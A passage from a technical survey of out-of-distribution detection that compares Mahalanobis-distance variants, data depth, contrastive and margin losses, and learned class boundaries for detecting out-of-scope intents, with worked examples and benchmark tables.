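The final layer of an ordinary classifier has the same form. Softmax discards the term that grows as an embedding moves away from the origin in any direction, because that term cancels in the derivation. In the worked example, the logit of the second class minus that of the first is 24h₂ − 72, where h₂ is the second coordinate, so the first coordinate has no effect. A point at (30, 0) is 15 standard deviations from the nearest mean, which gives it a squared Mahalanobis distance of 225. It still gets the same softmax probabilities as a point at that mean, with a confidence of almost 100%.

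Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on embeddings with many other distributions. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the embeddings "might" be Gaussian. As support, they showed that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. This result shows that the class means are well separated, but it is much weaker evidence about the shape of each class's distribution, which determines how far an ID embedding can lie from its class mean.

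### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance often does badly on near shifts. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) argue that this is because an input from a similar domain differs from ID inputs in only some directions. The other directions add random variation to the score, and when there are hundreds of them, this variation can hide the difference. In a simulation where OOD points differed from ID points in a single dimension, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.1%.

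Their solution is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings together, ignoring the labels, and to subtract the distance under this Gaussian:

s(x) = min over i of [(h − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)] − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the score is a log-likelihood ratio comparing the embedding's likelihood under the general distribution with its likelihood under the best-fitting class. In the simulation, the score raised the AUROC to 100%.

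In the worked example, the overall mean is (0, 3). The overall variance is still 4 for the first coordinate and 9.25 for the second, which is the variance of 0.25 within each class plus 9 for the squared distance of each class mean from the overall mean. A's distance under this Gaussian is 9/4 + 9/9.25 ≈ 3.22, so its relative distance is 2.25 − 3.22 ≈ −0.97. B's relative distance is 9 − 2.25/9.25 ≈ 8.76.

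| Point | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 0) | 9 | 2.25 | −0.97 |
| B = (0, 1.5) | 2.25 | 9 | 8.76 |
| C = (30, 0) | 900 | 225 | −0.97 |

The subtraction removes the first coordinate because the two classes have the same mean there. This helps if that coordinate is only noise, but it also gives the extreme point C the same relative distance as A. An OOD text that is unusual only in ways unrelated to the labels would get a normal score, as it would with MSP.

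On CLINC150, Ren and colleagues found that the relative score raised the AUROC of a frozen BERT from 75.5% to 92.0%. After fine-tuning, relative distance did no better than plain distance, scoring 97.6% against 97.9%, while MSP scored 97.0%. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that are irrelevant to the labels.

Relative distance also outperformed plain distance on DNA sequences, with an AUROC of 72.0% compared with 55.9% for a fine-tuned BERT-style model. Plain distance had reached 77.5% early in fine-tuning, before the model had learned the task well, and then declined. Fort and colleagues also reported 77.5% for their DNA transformer, so their result may depend heavily on when training stopped.

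### Which directions carry the signal

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, rewrite the distance using principal components. These are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … sorted by how much ID embeddings vary along them, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … In this form, the squared distance from a mean μ is a simple sum:

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) = sum over j of [uⱼᵀ(h − μ)]² / λⱼ

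On the training data, each term averages exactly 1 when μ is the mean of the text's own class. A direction with 0.01% of the total variance therefore contributes as much to the average score as a direction with 50%.

Kamoi and Kobayashi use this form to define two variants. Partial Mahalanobis distance adds up only some of the terms. Marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores the labels and measures the distance from the overall mean μ₀ with the overall covariance Σ₀, which is the quantity that Ren and colleagues later subtracted. They tested both on an image classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings, using CIFAR-10 as ID and the house numbers as OOD:

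| Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis distance | 93.9 |
| Partial, components 1–9 | 88.1 |
| Partial, components 10–512 | 94.1 |
| Marginal | 93.9 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 89.3 |

The first nine components hold about 70% of the variance, yet leaving them out did not worsen OOD detection. In a related test, a classifier that used only those nine components was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all of them, while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. The directions that helped detect OOD images were therefore nearly useless for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method does not work for the reason Lee and colleagues gave, and that it should combine well with confidence-based scores.

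Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a nearer shift, between two collections of small images, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked normal in the rest. The two results are compatible if unfamiliar kinds of image vary in directions where ID images do not, while new classes of familiar images mostly recombine features that the classifier already uses. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) shows that the most useful directions also depend on the model. For some of the image models it tested, a few high-variance directions were enough for good detection. Others required almost all of the directions, and one did best with mainly the low-variance ones.

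### The geometry of a fine-tuned RoBERTa

Podolskiy and colleagues did a similar analysis on text, measuring how the class means of their fine-tuned RoBERTa and GloVe-based CNN were arranged and how closely the ID requests clustered around those means. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the first two measures. The SNIPS rows come from one choice of held-out intents.

| Dataset | Model | Cosine between class means | Length of class means | Cosine between a request and its class mean |
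|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | RoBERTa | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 0.96 |
| CLINC150 | CNN | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 23.07 ± 1.38 | 0.92 |
| ROSTD | RoBERTa | −0.05 ± 0.13 | 18.09 ± 0.36 | 0.95 |
| ROSTD | CNN | 0.24 ± 0.09 | 19.12 ± 1.11 | 0.96 |
| SNIPS | RoBERTa | −0.16 ± 0.12 | 18.57 ± 0.64 | 0.98 |
| SNIPS | CNN | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 18.29 ± 1.08 | 0.99 |

RoBERTa's class means are nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines close to 0, and their lengths vary by only 1–3%, so they lie roughly on a sphere. The CNN's means point in more similar directions, and their lengths vary by about 6%. RoBERTa's small negative cosines fit a pattern in which the means spread out as evenly as possible. For n vectors of equal length, the most even arrangement has a cosine of −1/(n − 1) between every pair, which is −0.01 for the 150 intents of CLINC150, −0.09 for the 12 of ROSTD and −0.25 for five intents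 of SNIPS.

The requests gather tightly around their class means in both models, so RoBERTa's advantage seems to come more from wider separation between clusters than from tighter clusters. Some fine-tuning methods add losses meant to tighten clusters or push them apart.

Podolskiy and colleagues then plotted the individual terms of the principal-component sum for each CLINC150 test request. With the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the terms rose beyond the 150th component, where ID text has low variance, for out-of-scope requests but not for valid ones. They explain that valid requests lie close to 150 class means, which span at most 150 directions, so only unfamiliar requests extend far into the remaining directions. This explanation suits the marginal distance best, because the standard distance subtracts the class means first. The pattern was missing in the CNN and in RoBERTa before fine-tuning,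 so it appears to result from fine-tuning a pretrained model.

All the Mahalanobis variants clearly beat Euclidean distance on these datasets, and they differed little. None of them helps when an out-of-scope request falls inside a known cluster. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message aloud.

In image classifiers, an ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so *MahaVar* (2026) uses how much the distances vary across classes as well as the smallest distance.

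### Are the embeddings Gaussian?

If the embeddings of a class were Gaussian in 768 dimensions, their squared distances from the class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 39. Researchers could then set a threshold of about 834 to accept 95% of the texts in that class, without needing reference texts. In practice, they usually set the threshold from observed scores, so a detector can work even if the embeddings aren't Gaussian, though detection can be worse. If the true distribution has heavier tails, more ID texts lie far from the mean, so the threshold must be higher to accept 95% of them, which also lets in more OOD text.

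Testing for normality in so many dimensions is difficult. *QAEncoder* (2024), a paper on retrieving answers to questions, found that the Henze–Zirkler test, a standard multivariate test, often rejected normality for synthetic 768-dimensional Gaussian data unless the sample was very large. The paper instead compares the squared Mahalanobis distances of question embeddings with the chi-squared distribution, and takes a close match as support for normality. It also tests each dimension separately.

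*"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021) compares individual dimensions of BERT's embeddings with a normal distribution. The first dimension and ten randomly chosen others all matched well. The comparison was visual because a formal test on more than 200,000 embeddings would reject normality over trivial deviations.

These results are encouraging but indirect. Each coordinate can look Gaussian on its own even when the joint distribution is far from Gaussian. Both studies also examine general-purpose embeddings, whereas the score assumes that a classifier's embeddings are Gaussian within each class.

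*Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) tested whether the hundreds of numbers inside one BERT word vector follow a bell curve, and the test rejected this for many vectors. The assumption behind Mahalanobis distance is about how a coordinate varies from text to text. The result doesn't contradict that assumption, because the numbers within one vector can have any distribution.

Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether embeddings are Gaussian. *Igeood* (2022) tested each coordinate and class separately in one network and found that values were nearly Gaussian in most layers, but sometimes not in the last block, which is close to where detectors usually take their embeddings. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that embeddings had much heavier tails than a Gaussian in several image models where Mahalanobis distance worked badly, and were close to Gaussian in a model where it worked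 well.

*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses Gaussian models of embeddings to detect odd sentences, but acknowledges that the embeddings are sometimes not Gaussian. It keeps the Gaussian because no other distribution with the same mean and covariance makes fewer assumptions, and because it is unclear which alternative would fit better.

### Do the classes share a covariance?

Kamoi and Kobayashi call the assumption of a shared covariance unreasonable. A softmax classifier's logits depend on the angle between the embedding and each class's weight vector, so the embeddings of a class tend to stretch along a line from the origin. Each class then has its own long axis, so a single covariance cannot describe them all. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) found that the assumption failed even in the final layers of a very simple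 image classifier, and gave each class its own covariance.

Because the classes share one covariance, the detector will tend to miss OOD text near compact classes and raise false alarms in spread-out ones. In the worked example, if the variance of the second coordinate were 0.0625 in the first class and 0.4375 in the second, the average would still be 0.25, so Σ would not change. A point one unit from either class's mean along this coordinate would get a squared distance of 4. In the first class, that point would be four standard deviations out and almost certainly OOD, but in the second it would be only 1.5 standard deviations out, which is unremarkable.

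Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes far more data. CLINC150 has about 100 training requests per intent, and 100 points can vary in at most 99 directions. The embeddings have more dimensions than that, so the covariance matrix of a single intent would have no inverse. A compromise is to give each class its own variances but ignore correlations between coordinates. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) found that these diagonal models beat a shared covariance on near shifts. Models with a full covariance for each class stopped improving once the embeddings reached 128 dimensions.

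### Does each class form one cluster?

The score also assumes that each class has a single centre. If requests for one intent took two very different forms, they could produce two clusters with an almost empty gap between them. The class mean would lie in the gap, and an OOD text there would get a lower score than a typical valid request.

*Rainproof* (2022) considers the assumption reasonable for text classifiers that fit a Gaussian to each class, but not for models that generate text, which have no classes to separate and whose embeddings form several clusters. Podolskiy and colleagues' results on ROSTD support this view of classifiers. In the version with three merged classes, each class covered several kinds of request, but RoBERTa's AUROC with Mahalanobis distance was still 99.8%. Fine-tuning may have pulled the requests in each broad class together, though ROSTD's OOD requests are also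 very easy for RoBERTa to detect.

### Are there enough texts to estimate the covariance?

The best evidence on text concerns the number of examples used to estimate the covariance. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on only five requests for each of ROSTD's 12 intents. The AUROC was 85.0% when they estimated the covariance from those 60 requests, and 98.9% when they used the same kind of model but estimated the covariance from all 30,000 training requests. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 or so requests. Five examples per intent were evidently enough to produce useful embeddings, and the poor results came mainly from the covariance estimate.

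With 60 embeddings in 768 dimensions, the sample varies in at most 59 directions, so Σ has no inverse. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, gives zero weight to every direction in which the sample does not vary. This discards at least 709 directions, including many of the low-variance ones where Podolskiy and colleagues found signs of OOD text.

Shrinkage is a better solution. It mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

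Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α · v · I

Here v is the average variance over all dimensions, and α sets the strength of the mixture. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. In the worked example, v is 2.125. With the α of 0.1 that Talur and colleagues used, Σ changes from diag(4, 0.25) to about diag(3.81, 0.44). The squared distances become 2.4 for A and 5.1 for B, so B is still more unusual, but by a smaller margin. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the best α from the data, and in these experiments it did about as well as the fixed value.

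The table gives AUROC percentages for five training requests per intent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Training requests | Plain covariance | Shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

Without shrinkage, Mahalanobis distance was much worse than MSP on three of the four tests. With shrinkage, it was slightly ahead of MSP on all four and ahead of energy on all but CLINC150. These leads were small compared with the variation between runs, which was about three points or more on the ROSTD and SNIPS tests. Shrinkage made no difference on CLINC150 with ten requests per intent, or 1,500 in all.

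More intents provide more data for estimating the shared covariance, but they also make detection harder because the score uses the distance to the nearest class mean. Talur and colleagues found that going from 3 to 20 CLINC150 intents reduced this distance by 20% for out-of-scope requests.

*ReMaD* drops the directions with the least variance before inverting the covariance, on the grounds that they are mostly noise. This is sensible when the covariance estimate is poor. But the results of Kamoi and Kobayashi and of Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that it could remove the most useful directions when there is plenty of data.

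### Are the vectors of comparable length?

In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, nearly all vectors have about the same length. Müller and Hein found that the embeddings of many image models don't have this property. In one such model, SwinV2, lengths varied widely within and between classes, and the score largely followed the length. Short vectors got low scores whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted OOD images with short embeddings. It even accepted simple artificial images, such as a single block of colour, because they tend to produce short vectors.

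Their remedy is to scale every embedding, including those of new inputs, to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance or computing distances. For SwinV2, this reduced FPR95 on one OOD dataset from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also made the classes' variances more alike, which better fits the assumption of a shared covariance. Over 44 image models, the mean FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three models got worse, and two of those had embeddings already close to Gaussian.

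Janiak and colleagues generalise this by dividing each embedding by ‖h‖^β. Setting β to 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and setting it to 1 scales it to length 1. The best value varied across image models and datasets, and their method for choosing β uses only in-distribution images.

It is uncertain how much text classifiers would benefit. In Podolskiy and colleagues' data, the lengths of RoBERTa's class means differed by only a few per cent, which suggests that the problem is milder there. However, the vectors for individual texts can vary in length much more than the class means do, and the image results show that models with the same basic design can differ greatly.

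### Scores based on data depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, avoid both the Gaussian model and the inverse covariance by using data depth, which measures how central a point is in a cloud. They draw many random directions u. For each one, they compute F, the share of the predicted class's training texts that lie on one side of the new text along that direction. The depth is an average:

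depth(h) = average over u of min(F, 1 − F)

A text in the middle of the class has about half the training texts on each side in every direction, so its depth is close to 0.5. A text at the edge has a depth close to 0. Because the method uses only rank order, a few extreme training texts cannot distort the depth scores.

Colombo and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with depth on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers for sentiment, newsgroup posts and question types, mostly with OOD text from unrelated datasets. On the last layer's embeddings, Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher mean AUROC than depth (93.8% vs. 92.6%). When they averaged the embeddings from all layers, mean AUROC rose to 97.0% for depth and fell to 81.2% for Mahalanobis distance. They suggest that the Gaussian assumption may be too strong for averaged embeddings.

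Their results also limit what we can conclude from the intent experiments. For RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance on the last layer averaged 91.7%, the same as energy and almost the same as MSP (91.4%). For BERT, it averaged 95.9%, compared with 89.6% for MSP. Mahalanobis distance did best with the question-type classifier (99.0%) and worst with the SST-2 classifier (86.3%).

The worked example suggests one reason why depth did not perform best on the last layer. If the first class is Gaussian, A has a depth of about 0.11 and B about 0.23, so depth ranks A as more unusual, as Euclidean distance does. Most random directions include some of the high-variance first coordinate, which obscures B's deviation in the second. Depth does not need a covariance estimate, but it is less sensitive to the low-variance directions in which out-of-scope requests stood out in the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

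## Contrastive and margin-based fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning often produces the tight, well-separated classes that suit Mahalanobis distance, but its training objective does not require them. Some researchers therefore add losses that pull texts of the same class together and push different classes apart, hoping that OOD texts will fall in the gaps. Others learn a boundary around each class, or train the classifier on artificial OOD examples.

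### Why cross-entropy can leave classes loose

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for a text with true label y is −log p_y. It falls as the true label's logit rises above the others, but soon levels off near zero. With two labels, the loss is about 0.00005 when the true label's logit leads by 10, and about 0.000000002 when it leads by 20. Both texts contribute almost nothing to the gradient, although their embeddings may be far apart. The loss also stays the same when an embedding moves in any direction that leaves the gaps between the logits unchanged. Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, argue that this makes unknown intents hard to detect when they resemble known ones.

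### The supervised contrastive loss

A contrastive loss compares the texts in a training batch with one another. Zhou and colleagues tested two such losses on RoBERTa, each added to cross-entropy with a weight λ of 2:

L = L_ce + λ · L_cont

The first is the supervised contrastive loss, which earlier researchers had used to improve classification accuracy. For a batch of M texts, it is

L_scl = −(1/M) · sum over i of (1/|P(i)|) · sum over p in P(i) of log[exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / sum over a ≠ i of exp(zᵢ · zₐ/τ)]

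Here zᵢ is the embedding of text i scaled to length 1, so zᵢ · zₚ is a cosine similarity. P(i) is the set of other texts in the batch with the same label as text i, and |P(i)| is the size of that set. The temperature τ was 0.3. The fraction inside the logarithm is large when text i is much more similar to text p than to the rest of the batch.

Suppose a text has a cosine of 0.9 with the one other text of its class and 0.5 with each of two texts from another class. The fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.42. If the cosines with the other class fall to 0, the fraction rises to 0.91 and the loss drops to 0.09. The gradient on the embeddings is proportional to 1 minus the fraction, so it falls by about three quarters even though the two classes are only at right angles. Zhou and colleagues wanted a loss that would keep pushing the classes apart beyond this point.

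### The margin loss

Their alternative uses squared distances between the unscaled embeddings h. Its first part penalises distance within a class:

L_pos = sum over i of (1/|P(i)|) · sum over p in P(i) of ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖²

The second part penalises texts of different classes that are closer than a margin ξ. N(i) contains the texts in the batch whose label differs from that of text i:

L_neg = sum over i of (1/|N(i)|) · sum over n in N(i) of max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²)

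The full loss divides the total by the number of embedding dimensions d and the batch size M:

L_margin = (L_pos + L_neg) / (dM)

A fixed margin would be hard to tune without OOD examples, so Zhou and colleagues set the margin ξ in each batch to the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class.

Consider a batch of four texts with two-dimensional embeddings. Class 1 is at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and class 2 is at (0, 1) and (1, 1). The squared distance within class 1 is 4 and within class 2 it is 1, so the margin is 4. Each within-class pair counts once for each of its texts, which gives L_pos = 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The pairs from different classes are:

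| Class 1 text | Class 2 text | Squared distance | Shortfall from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Each of these pairs also counts twice, but with a weight of one half because every text has two texts in the other class. L_neg is therefore 3 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 7, and the loss is (10 + 7)/(2 · 4) = 17/8 = 2.125. The loss pulls together the two texts within each class and pushes apart every pair in the table except (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are already beyond the margin.

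If training then moves the class 1 texts to (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), the margin shrinks to 1. The closest texts of different classes have a squared distance of 1.25, which exceeds the margin, so the loss no longer pushes any pair apart. Only L_pos = 4 remains, giving a loss of 0.5. So the margin loss also stops separating classes once all texts of different classes are farther apart than any two texts of the same class. But it keeps tightening each class until all its texts coincide, which may be its more important effect.

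### Results on unrelated text

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large separately on four ID datasets: SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, which sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer required. For each ID dataset, they took OOD texts from those of the other three that had a different task, and from RTE, MNLI, Multi30K and WMT16. They trained with five random seeds and tuned the losses using only ID validation data. The table gives the mean FPR95 (%) over the four ID datasets.

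| Score | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.0 | 46.3 | 33.7 |
| Energy | 34.7 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 9.7 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.3 | 10.5 | 1.7 |

With Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss cut the share of OOD texts accepted as in-distribution from 7.3% to 1.7%, while the supervised contrastive loss raised it to 10.5%. Neither loss changed classification accuracy by more than 0.3 points on any dataset. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of loss, since replacing MSP with Mahalanobis distance cut the share accepted from 35.0% to 7.3% without contrastive training.

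About 80% of the margin loss's improvement came from the SST-2 classifier, whose FPR95 fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. The mean over the other three datasets fell only from 3.6% to 2.1%, mostly because it was already low. The loss also helped with other encoders, lowering FPR95 from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT Base and from 9.3% to 2.0% for RoBERTa Base.

Poor covariance estimates may have weakened the cross-entropy baseline. Zhou and colleagues estimated the covariance from validation sets with fewer texts (545 for TREC-10 and 872 for SST-2) than RoBERTa Large's embeddings have dimensions (1,024). Using shrinkage instead of the pseudoinverse might have improved the cross-entropy result on SST-2, which would have made the gain from the margin loss smaller. Fine-tuning may be unnecessary for shifts this large, since Uppaal and colleagues later found that a frozen RoBERTa did better than models trained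 with these losses.

### Results on a held-out class

The gains nearly disappeared on near shifts. To test these, Zhou and colleagues left one randomly chosen class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups out of training and used its texts as OOD, averaging results over five trials.

| Loss and score | TREC-10 AUROC | TREC-10 FPR95 | 20 Newsgroups AUROC | 20 Newsgroups FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 73.7 | 56.5 | 76.4 | 80.7 |
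| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 75.5 | 56.1 | 77.2 | 74.1 |
| Margin loss, MSP | 64.1 | 66.4 | 74.6 | 82.0 |
| Margin loss, Mahalanobis | 76.6 | 61.3 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

No method reached an AUROC of 80%. With Mahalanobis distance, the margin loss raised AUROC by about one point on both datasets, but the classifier also accepted more out-of-distribution questions on TREC-10. With maximum softmax probability (MSP), the margin loss made detection worse on both datasets.

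A likely reason is that the loss only trains the model to represent differences that separate the known classes. If a new class differs from a known one in some other way, the loss does not encourage the model to preserve that difference, and pulling the known class into a tighter cluster may even remove it. Text from an unrelated dataset differs in so many ways that some of the differences remain.

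### Margins between intents

Researchers working on virtual assistants had begun to shape embeddings before Zhou and colleagues. Lin and Xu used a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors, not a transformer, and trained it with the large-margin cosine loss from face recognition:

L = −log{exp[s(cos θ_y − m)] / (exp[s(cos θ_y − m)] + sum over j ≠ y of exp[s · cos θⱼ])}

θⱼ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of label j, s is a scaling factor of 30, and m is a margin of 0.35. Without the margin, a text with a cosine of 0.8 for its true label and 0.6 for the only other label would have a loss of 0.002. Subtracting 0.35 from the true label's cosine raises the loss to 4.5, so training continues to move the text towards its own class.

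To detect unknown intents, Lin and Xu used the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely the training texts surround a new text with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. If those neighbours are typically 0.1 from their own neighbours but the new text is 0.5 from each of them, its LOF is about 5. A text inside a cluster has an LOF close to 1. Because the comparison is local, LOF doesn't require a Gaussian model and can handle clusters of different densities.

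Lin and Xu trained on some of the intents in each dataset and treated the rest as unknown, averaging results over ten runs. On SNIPS with half the intents known, the margin raised F1 on unknown intents from 69.4% to 84.1%. On ATIS, a set of flight-related requests with 18 intents, F1 rose only from 61.8% to 63.4%. They attribute the weak results on ATIS to the similarity of its intents, which all belong to one domain.

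### Contrastive losses for intents

In *Modeling Discriminative Representations for Out-of-Domain Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on CLINC150 with the supervised contrastive loss for up to 100 epochs, then with cross-entropy for up to ten more. With BERT and Mahalanobis distance, F1 on out-of-scope requests rose from 66.2% to 68.0%, averaged over five runs. The average variance within an intent fell by about a fifth.

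In tests with an LSTM, F1 depended on the order of training. Cross-entropy alone gave 65.2%, contrastive training followed by cross-entropy gave 67.7%, and training with both losses at once gave 67.3%. Applying the contrastive loss last gave only 63.4% and lowered F1 on valid requests by four points. The contrastive loss had improved the arrangement of the embeddings but disrupted their connection to the labels.

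With 150 intents, small batches leave many requests without another request of the same intent to be pulled towards. If the LSTM's batches of 50 were random samples, this would be true of about 72% of the requests in a batch. Zeng and colleagues also created an altered copy of each request, by changing its input vectors slightly in the direction that most increased the classification loss, and treated the copy as another example of the same intent. This gives every request at least one partner, so part of the gain comes from the copies. Increasing the batch size to 200 raised F1 by a further point.

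The method helped most when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the training requests, it raised the LSTM's F1 on out-of-scope requests from 42.2% to 50.1%.

In *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022) argue against pulling a whole class together. If an out-of-scope request falls in a gap between two clusters of the same intent, compressing the intent into one cluster closes the gap and makes the request look valid. Their loss therefore pulls each request only towards its k nearest neighbours with the same intent, and pushes it away from requests with other intents.

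Finding true neighbours requires many candidates, so Zhou, Liu and Qiu kept a queue of 6,500 to 8,000 recent embeddings, computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder. With LOF as the score for both methods, F1 on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests was 76.4% with their training and 70.1% with Zeng and colleagues'. In a two-dimensional plot, one intent about vaccines split into three clusters with k = 5 and two with k = 15, consistent with the argument. F1 also rose and then fell as k increased. But the comparison with Zeng and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of using neighbours, because the queue also supplied far more examples of other intents, and they credit the queue with much of the improvement.

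They chose LOF partly because the embeddings did not look Gaussian. They tested each dimension of the embeddings produced by Zeng and colleagues' training for normality, separately within each intent, and kept the 128 dimensions that looked most normal. Even among these, the test rejected normality for 43% on CLINC150 and 79% on StackOverflow, a set of technical question titles on 20 topics.

### Why the supervised contrastive loss helps only sometimes

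The supervised contrastive loss improved detection for Zeng and colleagues but made it worse on average for Zhou and colleagues. The number of classes may explain the difference. With only two labels, a model can minimise the loss by placing all positive reviews at one point and all negative reviews at the opposite one, keeping little other information about the text. A model with 150 intents has to preserve many more distinctions, which may also help it recognise something new. However, Zhou and colleagues' results show no clear trend with the number of classes. With Mahalanobis distance, the loss raised FPR95 from 18.3% to 26.6% on SST-2 (two classes) and from 7.3% to 11.6% on 20 Newsgroups (20 classes), but lowered it from 2.7% to 1.9% on TREC-10 (six classes).

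How much the training harms detection depends on the score used. On TREC-10, it raised the FPR95 of MSP from 7.6% to 36.4% but slightly improved detection with Mahalanobis distance. However, Zeng and colleagues found gains with MSP, LOF and Mahalanobis distance, so the choice of score alone can't explain why the results disagree.

The kind of shift is a more plausible cause. CLINC150's out-of-scope requests resemble valid ones, and Zeng and colleagues found that the loss increased the distance between an intent and its nearest neighbours most of all, which creates space where confusable requests are likely to fall. Zhou and colleagues tested the loss only on unrelated datasets, where ordinary fine-tuning already did well and extra space between known classes was less useful. They left it out of their held-out-class test, which would have been the closest comparison. The two studies also differed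 in their training schedules, measures and use of altered copies, so the explanation remains untested.

### Learning a boundary for each class

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, keep ordinary cross-entropy training and change the decision rule. They fine-tune BERT on the known intents, compute the mean embedding c of each, and learn a radius Δ for a ball around it. A request outside every ball counts as unknown, and any other request gets the label of the nearest mean. The loss for the radii is the average gap between a text's distance and its class's radius:

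L_b = average over training texts of | ‖h − c_y‖ − Δ_y |

Each text outside the ball pushes the radius outward, and each text inside pulls it inward equally strongly, so the loss is smallest when the radius equals the texts' median distance from the center. For training texts at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, that radius would be 3.

A radius at the median would leave about half of each class outside its ball, so recall on known intents would be about 50% and F1 could not exceed 67% even with perfect precision. But Zhang and colleagues say the balls contain most of the known requests, and they report an F1 of 86% on known intents for BANKING77 with three quarters of the intents known. The radii were evidently wider in practice than the formula implies. *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) introduces DA-ADB, which combines the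 same kind of learned boundary with embeddings trained to take distance into account.

The table compares adaptive boundaries with the best of four earlier methods on F1 (%) for the unknown class, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the F1 of a detector that flags every request.

| Dataset | Intents known | Best earlier method | Adaptive boundaries | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
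| BANKING77 | 25% | 70.4 | 84.6 | 86 |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 58.5 | 66.5 | 40 |
| CLINC150 | 25% | 87.3 | 91.8 | 89 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 81.2 | 83.9 | 58 |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 49.3 | 90.9 | 86 |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 44.9 | 73.9 | 40 |

When only a quarter of the intents are known, at least three quarters of the test requests are unknown, so flagging every request as unknown scores well on this measure even though it rejects every valid request. The results with 75% of intents known are more informative. Adaptive boundaries still score highest there, by margins ranging from under 3 points to 29.

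Part of the advantage comes from better thresholds. Zhang and colleagues gave MSP a fixed threshold of 0.5, and it scored an F1 of 13% on StackOverflow with 25% of the classes known. BERT was probably more than 50% confident about most unknown questions, and a stricter threshold might have caught many of them. The experiment shows that learned radii beat the other methods' default settings, but not that distance to a class mean is a better score.

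### Training on synthetic outliers

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, remove the separate threshold altogether. They give a classifier with K known intents one more label for out-of-scope requests, and train it with cross-entropy on two kinds of artificial example. Open-domain outliers are sentences from unrelated public datasets. Synthetic outliers are mixtures of the embeddings of two requests with different intents:

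h_oos = θ · h₁ + (1 − θ) · h₂, with θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

Mixing embeddings takes little compute and requires no new text. The mixtures lie between known intents, where confusable requests are likely to fall, while the open-domain sentences cover more distant regions. Zhan and colleagues found the mixtures much more useful than the open-domain sentences. However, a single valid request makes up at least 95% of about 10% of the mixtures, and the classifier learns to reject these too.

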